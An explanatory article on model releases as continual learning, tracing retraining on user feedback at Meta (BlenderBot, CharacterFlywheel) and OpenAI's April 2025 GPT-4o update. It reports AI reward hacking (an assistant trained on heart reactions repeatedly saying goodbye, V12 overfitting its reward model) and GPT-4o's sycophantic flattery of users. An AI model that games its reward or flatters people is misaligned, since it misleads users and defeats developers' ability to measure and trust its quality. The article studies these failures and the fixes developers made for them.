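# Successive model releases as a form of continual learning: how AI labs train user feedback into new versions

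## Model versions, training and continual learning

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually stops learning once its developer releases it. It can repeat a mistake that a user has already corrected, because the correction doesn't carry over to the next conversation. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) points out that finishing one task doesn't improve the model's chances on the next one like it. However, the developer can keep conversations, ratings and complaints, and train the next version partly on them. Users then get a new model with the same family name and fewer of the old mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether a series of releases like this counts as continual learning.

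Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author of textbooks on language models, argued in January 2026 that successive model releases are a form of continual learning. In *State of AI in 2026*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that labs already update weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour) in response to experience. He thought the real distinction was whether they do so for each person or for one model that everybody shares. As an example of updating a shared model, he gave OpenAI's step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. He called this a "quick curated update", in which the community reported what the model could not do, and OpenAI changed the weights and released the next model.

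Raschka also considered reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or a known answer checks the model's output, a finer-grained example of continual learning, since the weights change as the training runs. He thought updating weights separately for each person would cost too much even for OpenAI, and was feasible only on the user's own device, where the user pays for the computing.

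However, the description of TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2026*, another interview with Raschka, lists continual learning among the field's persistent challenges. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI and was Fridman's other guest, said that an editor who is told about a mistake once doesn't repeat it, but a language model can't modify itself in this way.

### What training changes

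Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each guess to make the right continuation a little more likely. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but has no consistent way of answering people until it goes through post-training.

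OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains the models behind ChatGPT. It first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the weights are adjusted to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. At any point, the developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and a released version is a checkpoint that passed its tests.

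Suppose a bookkeeper in Manchester uploads a spreadsheet of invoices and asks for monthly totals. One column contains the dates 03/04/2024 and 17/04/2024. The second date must be 17 April because there is no seventeenth month, so the first is almost certainly 3 April. The model reads the first date in the American order and counts that invoice under March. When the bookkeeper objects, the model redoes the sum, but it makes the same error with next month's spreadsheet.

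The example is invented, but models do have trouble with dates. One cause is the tokeniser, a program that cuts text into chunks before the model processes it. *Date Fragments* (2025) gives the example of 2025-03-14 split into six pieces that no longer line up with year, month and day, although larger models largely make up for this. In *PRIMETIME*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025) asked models to convert dates in messy formats to a standard one. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, got between 89 and 98 out of 100 right, depending on the prompt. Gaere and von Wangenheim left out all-number dates such as 03/04/2024 because these have no single right answer. The bookkeeper's problem is therefore slightly different, since the model has to use the rest of the column.

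When a model apologises for an error in a conversation, its weights don't change. To remove the error from the model itself, the developer has to train it on examples of the error and save a new checkpoint.

### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Continual learning means learning from experience that arrives over time while keeping what earlier experience taught. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write that a learner should take in one thing after another and end up behaving as if it had seen them all together. This standard is demanding because the same weights serve many abilities, so changing them to improve how a model handles dates may make it worse at converting currencies. Researchers call the ability to learn new things plasticity and the ability to retain old ones stability, and too much of either damages the other. Catastrophic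 forgetting occurs when training on something new wipes out a large part of an earlier ability.

*Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from 2021 in which researchers had trained a language model on news up to 2017. The model did badly on articles from 2018 and 2019, mostly because of newly coined words and proper nouns such as "Khashoggi". Updating it on the new articles lowered its perplexity (roughly, how poorly it predicts a text) by 10% on those two years. Perplexity on the earlier years rose by 5%, so the updated model was worse overall when every year was weighted equally.

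Averages can also hide a loss. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after the $k$-th round of training. Wang and colleagues give a standard measure, backward transfer:

$$\mathrm{BWT}_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(a_{k,j}-a_{j,j}\right)$$

Backward transfer is the average change in score on older tasks, each measured since the round of training that taught it, and a negative value usually means forgetting. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a guide for practitioners, gives an example with illustrative scores. A third round of training raises task C from 35% to 80%, and the average over three tasks rises from 65% to 76%. But task A has fallen to 70% from the 80% it reached when the model first learned it, and task B has gained three points, so backward transfer is −3.5 points. Someone who used the model mainly for task A now has a worse product, even though the average rose. Developers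 call this kind of loss a regression, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how often updates cause one.

The definition allows learning to happen at intervals. Wang and colleagues' formulation lets training data arrive in batches, and AI Engineer's guide says explicitly that continual learning can use periodic batches. *Lecture 6* (Tobin, Le and Rachakonda, 2022), the notes to a course on building machine-learning products, describes continual learning as "training a sequence of models" on the data that comes in from use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea directly to language models. It treats post-training as a continual-learning problem because developers keep revising a model after deployment and each revision puts earlier gains at risk.

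Fridman's own definition was stricter, reserving the term for weights that change continuously, rapidly and frequently. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) also lists periodic retraining and continual learning as separate techniques, because testers can compare a retrained model with a frozen earlier one before release, whereas a model that never stops changing needs constant monitoring. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that training a model and then fixing it only delays the problem. The same complaint has motivated several attempts to make deployed models learn. On timing alone, though, the research definition supports Raschka.

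It is less clear what one version passes on to the next. In the classical research problem, the learner has little or no access to its old data, so the weights must carry everything forward. A lab that has stored its old examples can mix them with the new ones. Verwimp and colleagues point out that storing data costs much less than training on it. For example, storing ImageNet, a standard collection of images, costs 66 cents a month, while training a model on it once costs about $500.

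Jiang, Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of upgrade in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), a survey led from the Chinese technology company Huawei. A developer can start version 1.1 from the weights of version 1, or train again so that the new version inherits only the data and the methods. Raschka's description of updating the weights suggests the first kind. OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a base model, not from the last release, which looks more like the second. If so, much of what accumulates from version to version is in the lab's collection of examples and reward signals, which the lab uses to train the weights anew each time.

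### Where a lesson can be stored

A correction to the date error can go into weights shared by all users, weights specific to one user or organisation, or text that the system supplies to a model whose weights stay fixed.

Raschka's example concerns weights shared by all users. The lab trains the model to look down the column of dates before deciding whether the day or the month comes first. The next release does this for the bookkeeper in Manchester and also for a hospital in Ohio that never complained. A lesson stored in shared weights has to be right for everyone, and a rule that the day always comes first would make the model misread the hospital's dates.

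The accounting firm could safely train that rule into its own weights. Jiang and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which companies tune a general model for medicine, law or finance, then tune the result again for a single application. One method that takes little compute is a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added alongside the model's existing ones to modify their effect. Gaere and von Wangenheim trained such adapters for small open models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which then converted unfamiliar dates with perfect accuracy, as GPT-5 had not. The drawback is that a firm has to rebuild its specialised abilities when it moves to a newer general model, or else accept the old model's limits.

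Updating a model separately for each user raises Raschka's objection about cost. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback is lost certification. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals apply to one exact set of weights, and they no longer hold once the weights change. If that is right, moving the learning onto people's phones would spare the lab the computing bill but leave the harder problem unsolved, since no one would have tested the version on any particular phone.

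Adding text to a model's context can change its behavior without training the model. The bookkeeper can write "dates in these files put the day first" at the top of each request, or a memory feature can save that sentence and insert it into later conversations. Lambert was optimistic that a capable model with enough good context would at least appear to learn fast. Adding context is already the main way long-running agents adapt, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep working across many sessions. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) treats it as continual learning in the full sense. In that paper, the model's weights stay fixed, each batch of training data changes only a store of prompts and skills, and the usual measures of plasticity and stability apply to that text.

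The PRIMETIME results give some idea of how much text in the prompt can help a model with dates. GPT-5 scored highest with prompts that included worked examples and lowest with a bare request, though on 100 dates some of that gap may be chance. Raschka saw two limits to relying on stored notes. The model has to process them again each time, which costs money, and they convey preferences without unlocking new capabilities. For example, a note about day order doesn't help a model that can't parse the date.

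### The staged update

Of these options only a change to the shared weights turns one person's complaint into an improvement for strangers. Developers get there by a repeating cycle. Tobin and colleagues set it out for machine-learning products in general, and OpenAI's account fills in the later steps for ChatGPT. With the date error, it would run as follows:

1. Collect. The developer logs conversations, ratings and complaints, the bookkeeper's among them.
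2. Select. Staff or software decide which cases are worth training on and attach the right answers. Dozens of misread spreadsheets make a pattern, and a single one probably gets lost.
3. Train. The selected cases become examples to imitate or tasks to practise, and post-training produces a candidate checkpoint. OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model.
4. Test. The candidate goes through fixed sets of questions, safety checks and hands-on trials by staff, who need to look at old abilities as well as dates. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.
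5. Release. The new checkpoint replaces the old one for all users. The developer keeps the old one in case it has to go back.
6. Observe. The developer watches how the new version performs in use, and fresh complaints start the next round.

The time between updates can vary widely. Tobin and colleagues suggested, as a simple starting point, retraining once a week on the last month's data. OpenAI counted five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in the year after its launch in May 2024. Tobin and colleagues also warned that every retraining is risky, because the new data may be corrupt, unrepresentative or planted by an attacker.

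Ways of learning from feedback differ in who gives it, what changes, how long the change takes to arrive, and who benefits. If a lab trains its next model on a bookkeeper's complaint, the shared weights change and every user gets the correction with that release. A saved note would help the bookkeeper the same afternoon but wouldn't help other users.

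## 2022 to 2025: retraining chat models on their users' conversations

Meta's researchers have described their staged updates in detail, first for a research chatbot called BlenderBot and later for the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The later account covers fifteen versions of one model, including one release after which users wrote less. The methods go back to experiments that began in 2022.

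### Early chatbots trained on feedback

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022, published at ACL 2023), Xu, Ung and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on a deployed chatbot. They paid crowdworkers to hold over 14,000 conversations with chatbots, most of which could search the internet, on tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. The worker marked each reply as good or bad. For a bad reply, the worker also described the problem in free text, picked the step that had gone wrong, and supplied a correction. The correction could be a better search query, the relevant passage from the search results, or a better reply.

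The more specific the feedback, the more it helped. BlenderBot 2 gave good replies 33.2% of the time before this training. Using the good-or-bad marks to rank candidate replies raised that to 36.1%. Training on written comments raised it to 37.0%, on corrected replies to 40.3%, and on corrections to the faulty step to 42.0%. The best result, 47.0%, came from combining corrections to the faulty step with the good-or-bad marks in a method called DIRECTOR, in which the model estimates both how likely each possible next word is and whether it leads towards a bad reply. But Xu and colleagues were paying their testers, and they warned that asking ordinary users for this much detail might drive them away.

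Meta also used feedback on earlier models to train a much larger one. Workers had corrected replies from models with about 3 billion weights, and Meta used those corrections in training BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion. BlenderBot 3 gave good replies 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a model of the same size that was only given a few worked examples in its prompt, although BlenderBot 3 had other dialogue training too.

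Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as an agent that "continually" learns. It defines the word in a footnote as learning over time from the model's conversations, with training in "successive large batches" and no online updates. Raschka used the term in a similar sense more than three years later.

Members of the public gave less reliable feedback than paid workers. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) found that about 30% of participants were trying to trick the chatbot or sending it abuse. Complaints that looked sincere were also unreliable. When users flagged replies as nonsensical, independent raters judged 53% of those replies to be good. The researchers therefore trained a reward model on the raters' judgements as well as the users'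 and used it to label the conversations. The retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%.

Developers of the early chat assistants relied mainly on paid workers, who chose the better of two replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward model and assistant roughly once a week, then gave the new assistant to the same pool of workers. To test whether the repeated rounds helped, Anthropic trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest stage and another on an equal number spread over three stages. Workers preferred the assistant trained on data from all three stages.

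*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model, trained as weekly batches of comparisons came in. The third version learned only from replies written by the second, and it got worse at composing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by training on the best replies from all earlier versions. Anthropic retrained a new model in each round, and Meta went back to the base model, so neither company simply kept training its latest weights.

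### From conversations to comparisons

CharacterFlywheel is Meta's name for the cycle it used to improve its social chat models. Users design a character with a personality and instructions, and talk to it or share it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions built on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Staff and contractors tested the first seven between March and July 2024, and three of those also had small trials with real users. Meta launched publicly on 29 July 2024 and released eight more versions about a month apart, the last in March 2025.

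If a user creates a gruff sea captain from the 1800s and he starts answering with "OMG", Meta has to find that conversation among millions before it can correct the problem. Software removes anything that fails privacy or safety checks, then converts each remaining prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to find and discard near-duplicates. A final step adjusts the mixture so that at least 10% of the samples come from the opening of a conversation and no more than 3% come from any one character.

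Trained annotators then read the captain's description, the conversation so far and one or more possible replies. They answer questions about a reply, pick the more engaging of two, or rewrite a poor one. They always check whether the reply refuses a harmless request and whether it is a stock phrase the model keeps repeating. Separately, annotators chat with characters and mildly provoke them to see whether they stay in role. Meta also drops pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, since a reward model trained on them might just learn to prefer long replies or those with many emojis.

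### Turning comparisons into scores

The annotators' choices train the main reward model, which gives each reply a single number. Meta used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other. If $r_c$ is the score of the reply the annotator chose and $r_r$ the score of the one rejected,

$$P(\text{chosen preferred})=\sigma(r_c-r_r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

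Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make this probability higher, by lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to a reply in the captain's own voice and 0.5 to the one with "OMG". The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first reply is 0.73. If the annotator does prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator prefers the "OMG" reply, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the reply the annotator rejected, so the adjustment is nearly three times as large in the second case.

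Adding 10 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other replies to the same prompt. This caused a problem when Meta looked for difficult prompts to train on. Choosing prompts with low average scores brought in too many long conversations and made role-play and romantic chats four times as common as they should have been. Nie and colleagues switched to choosing prompts on which the model's own replies received widely different scores.

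### From scores to a new version

Meta next uses the reward model for rejection sampling. For each prompt from recent traffic, a model writes several replies, the reward model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if its score passes a threshold. The replies can come from a larger model with 405 billion weights, which Meta developed alongside the production model but considered too slow and expensive to deploy. The production model can then learn from the larger one's replies. Meta rebuilds the training set for every version.

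Three kinds of training follow:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the selected replies, together with safety examples, fixes for particular failures and some of the original Llama 3.1 training data.
2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs of replies without a separate reward model, making the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Meta used it as a small patch for urgent problems of safety and style.
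3. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores on fresh replies to the last message of recorded conversations. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference model. Meta eventually settled on group-relative policy optimisation, which judges each reply against the others written for the same prompt.

The supervised stage starts from Llama 3.1, not from the last CharacterFlywheel release, so earlier rounds contributed mainly data to V14: V13's conversations, the annotators' growing set of comparisons, and replies written by other models.

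Candidates then go through offline tests, including standard benchmarks, checks for problems such as preachiness and needless refusals, and a reward-model win rate, the share of prompts on which the new version's reply scores higher than the old one's. Before the launch, people also compared the two versions side by side. A candidate that passes goes into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one.

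The A/B test measures engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user took part. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who took part. For example, over seven days, three users might be active on seven, two and zero days and send 90, 10 and 0 messages. Breadth would be 9 of 21 possible days, or 43%, and depth would be 100 messages divided by two active users, or 50. Meta published only the percentage change in each measure.

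### Why Meta kept user reactions out of reinforcement learning

Unlike comparisons, users' reactions to replies cost nothing. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues had already trained a reward model at the chatbot company Chai Research to predict whether a user would keep talking. Their chatbot generated several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the number of returning users by more than 30%. The researchers assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot because they find it captivating.

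Meta tried training its general assistant, Meta AI, directly on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers chose the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users leave on about one message in a thousand. They trained a reward model to predict it and added the prediction to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a small weight on the new reward, Love reactions rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With three times the weight, reactions rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%.

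The heavily weighted version also said goodbye more often, because training rewarded it for attracting hearts and people tend to leave one when they say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and when one user typed gibberish, the assistant said goodbye repeatedly. This is reward hacking, because the score went up without the satisfaction it was supposed to measure. The reward model was good for comparing models only when none of them had been trained to raise its score. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant that hadn't been trained to attract hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions.

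For CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five signals: whether the user continues within ten minutes, leaves a Love reaction, a thumbs up or a thumbs down, or writes feedback. They found four biases that made these unsafe as direct targets for reinforcement learning:

- People seldom reward a clarifying question, and save their thumbs up for the final answer. An assistant that asked the bookkeeper whether the dates put the day first would gain nothing by it.
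- Reactions cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and farewells, so the signal favours flattery, a fault that also appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025.
- Some uses attract more positive reactions than others. A reward model can do well by recognising that a chat is romantic role-play without judging the reply.
- A user who has enjoyed the conversation so far may reward a mediocre last message.

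Meta ended up using only "continues the chat" and "thumbs up", which had agreed well with the annotator-trained reward model in a small study about which versions were better. It used them only as extra scores for ranking candidates in rejection sampling. This limits the damage from a bad signal, since it can affect only which reply is picked from those a model already writes. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model for as long as the score goes up, which can lead to replies like the endless goodbyes.

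### What the fifteen versions achieved

Before launch, progress was slow but fairly steady. Human judges preferred V3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons and V7 in 46.2%, while each version beat its predecessor only narrowly, by 52.5% to 47.5% at best. The figures from Nie and colleagues for the versions after launch are more uneven:

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic |
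|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Aug 2024 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| V9 | Sep 2024 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | Sep 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | Oct 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| V12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| V13 | Jan 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| V14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| V15 | Mar 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

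V11 and V14 were the clearest successes. The researchers count seven of the eight versions as improvements, but only six rose on both measures, and only four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) had statistically significant gains on both. Some of the gains also had little to do with learning from feedback. V9 introduced image generation on request, which alone raised breadth by about 1.7%, nearly all of that version's gain. V10 began sending images unprompted, which Meta describes as the main reason for its improvement.

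The model became much better at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, rose from 59.2% at V2 to 84.8% at V7. Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size scored 87.5%, so most of this rise recovered an ability that the starting model already had. The improvement in staying in character is more impressive. In mildly adversarial chats, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% at V2 to 5.8% at V8, as judged by another language model. On a broader set of tests across all fifteen versions, the share fell less, from about 27% to 16%. The model got worse at programming. V14 solved 55.8% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while the general-purpose Llama solved 86.0%.

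Of the documented cases, language matching is the closest to the bookkeeper's correction. The model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. Meta collected failures from live traffic, turned them into training examples, and gathered extra comparisons because the reward model tended to score English replies higher. Between V13 and V15, the share of replies in the right language rose from 62% to 86% for Hindi and from 45% to 87% for Hindi in Roman letters. In this case, training on some users' conversations changed the model within three months for everyone who wrote in Hindi.

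### How V12 overfitted its reward model

V12 was the best version Meta had made, judging by the reward model's scores on user traffic. It beat V11 on 70.7% of those prompts, while successful versions had mostly scored between 50% and 65%. But it won on only 43.7% of prompts from internal traffic, the conversations of staff and contractors. The results with real users were consistent with the lower internal score, as breadth rose only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

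Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. A reward model is trained on replies that annotators have compared, and can only extrapolate to replies unlike them. Some of the resulting scores are too high, and training a model to maximise its score pushes it towards those replies. As a safeguard, Meta had a second reward model that compares two replies directly instead of scoring each alone. It also favoured V12 on user traffic, by 66.8%. It may have failed to detect the problem because it was trained on the same store of comparisons.

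*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The experiments used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained a language model against a weaker copy of it. Scores from the large model rose at first, then levelled off or fell as training continued.

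Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more preference data helps. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $K$ the distance that training has moved the model from its starting point, measured by a quantity called KL divergence. The achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

Moving further from the starting point helps only until $K$ reaches about $\ln M$. After that, training mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. This limit rises slowly with more data because it is logarithmic, so going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would increase the achievable gain by about 9%. The formula fitted the researchers' experiments closely, though these again used a reward model in place of people.

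CharacterFlywheel's reward models also went out of date. The one trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on its own batch of recorded conversations, but only 56% to 58% on the next three batches. On later live chats with annotators, it did no better than chance. Retraining on all the comparisons collected so far restored accuracy on new batches without reducing it on old ones.

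*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested that remedy over four rounds with small models and simulated judges. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the chat model from its original checkpoint each time was also safer than continuing from the last round, because continuing often failed to undo early overfitting. Meta did both. But the experiments still showed some overfitting after four rounds, and V12 was Meta's twelfth version.

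After V12, Meta decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to this limit, but their figures show V14 at 68.1% on user traffic. V11 had reached 66.5% before the limit was set. V11 and V14 were the two best releases for breadth, and a strict ceiling would have blocked both. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version after launch. But this pattern is based on a single failure and could easily not hold for the next one.

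### Learning from the previous version's conversations

Meta also tested whether the source of the prompts used in reinforcement learning matters. Starting from one checkpoint, it trained one model on prompts from the latest version's traffic and another on prompts from older versions. The fresh prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The researchers call these prompts near-policy, meaning that the model in training writes new replies to conversations held with a recent, closely related model. Such conversations contain the situations that arise with the current model, including its current mistakes. The result is a good reason to release often, since each release produces the most useful conversations for training its successor.

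Training on these conversations can also spread bad habits from one version to the next. Language models tend to imitate the style of the conversation so far, and the previous version wrote half of the conversation in these prompts. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so that it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that the model was picking up the habit from the conversation history and amplifying it.

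Another possible explanation is that the reward model gave higher scores to a bubbly tone, and emojis increased along with it. A run on histories without emojis would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers don't describe one. They did write a program to strip overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from training examples and prompts. Repetitive phrases in live traffic then fell by 60%, which fits their explanation. So for the sea captain, training the reward model to penalise "OMG" might not be enough if the captain's old messages remain in the prompts.

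### What engagement measures

Breadth and depth measure whether people come back and how much they write, not whether a reply was true or the user was better off for the conversation. Someone may send five extra messages because the captain is good company, or because it keeps misunderstanding. Returning users are reasonable evidence of quality for an entertainment product, but would be weaker evidence for an accounting assistant, where the best outcome may be a correct total after a short conversation.

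Depth also has a statistical problem. It leaves out users who did nothing, so it can change because different users were active as well as because users behaved differently. In the example with three users, suppose an update persuades the third to try the product on one day and send two messages. Breadth rises from 43% to 48%, but depth falls from 50 messages to 34, even though nobody has written less.

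Nie and colleagues also show that engagement rose throughout the period after launch, and acknowledge that the models don't account for all of the increase. The A/B tests are better evidence, because both groups used the product in the same week. Multiplying the eight breadth results gives a total gain of about 21%. That figure includes the new image features and assumes that each improvement lasted beyond its seven-day test.

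## April 2025: the GPT-4o update that rewarded thumbs-up ratings

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model, and by Friday everyone had it. The new version was sycophantic and told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted a week later that it had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that when someone asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

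Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem but did not change the model's weights. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Like GPT-4o's other major updates, this one involved new post-training and went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests, which could block a release, focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users but also covered answers about subjects such as suicide and health. Staff then tried the model themselves, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and OpenAI ran an A/B test that measured side-by-side preferences, ratings and usage.

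For the April update, engineers built many candidates with slightly different training recipes. Tests of intelligence and safety narrowed these to a handful, and one, known inside the company as HH, clearly won the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

### How the rewards combined

The update included changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

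Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If $m$ is the main reward, $a$ is approval and $w$ is the weight on approval, the total reward is

$$R=(1-w)\,m+w\,a$$

The candid reply scores $0.8-0.3w$ and the flattering one $0.6+0.3w$, so the flattering reply scores higher once the weight $w$ exceeds one third. At a weight of 0.25, the candid reply scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.675. At 0.4, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more common.

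The same arithmetic shows how two changes can each pass a test alone but fail together. If the developer raises the weight on approval from 0.1 to 0.3, the candid reply still wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If a change to memory instead makes the flattering reply sound better informed, its main reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7, but with the old weight of 0.1 the candid reply still wins by 0.77 to 0.72. If the developer makes both changes, the flattering reply wins by 0.76 to 0.71.

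These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its real weights. OpenAI said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating HH attributed the problem to the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

It is unclear whether this use of ratings was new. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company already used ratings to shape its models and that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was surprised OpenAI seemed to be using ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

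### Why the review let it through

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy specifically. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made their work part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B test had a different weakness, because it judged HH partly by the thumbs ratings that OpenAI had trained it to earn. A good result therefore confirmed that the training had worked, but was poor evidence that the replies were better. Measuring side-by-side preferences and return visits doesn't solve this problem if people also prefer flattery and come back for it. A short trial also wouldn't show that someone had followed bad advice and regretted it a month later.

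The best warning came from the vibe checks. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI trusted good numbers from real users over a few people's impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

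### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was staff judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, offer an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers, and publish notes on the limitations of even small updates. In its first statement, it had promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

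OpenAI was using the sycophancy test by August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, says that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. In an offline test on a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The A/B results are more convincing, because a model trained to lower its sycophancy score would be expected to do well on a similar offline test.

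OpenAI then published new tests for related harms, including emotional reliance. In October 2025, it used them to compare the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. By March 2026, it had emotional-reliance scores for three successive versions, which rose from 0.945 to 0.952 and then 0.992, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI now reports less on sycophancy itself. The safety chapter of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, and neither does *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT. OpenAI may still be testing for it without publishing the results.

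The August card shows that OpenAI communicates more than it used to. It compares the new models with the May and June versions of their predecessor, whereas OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle.

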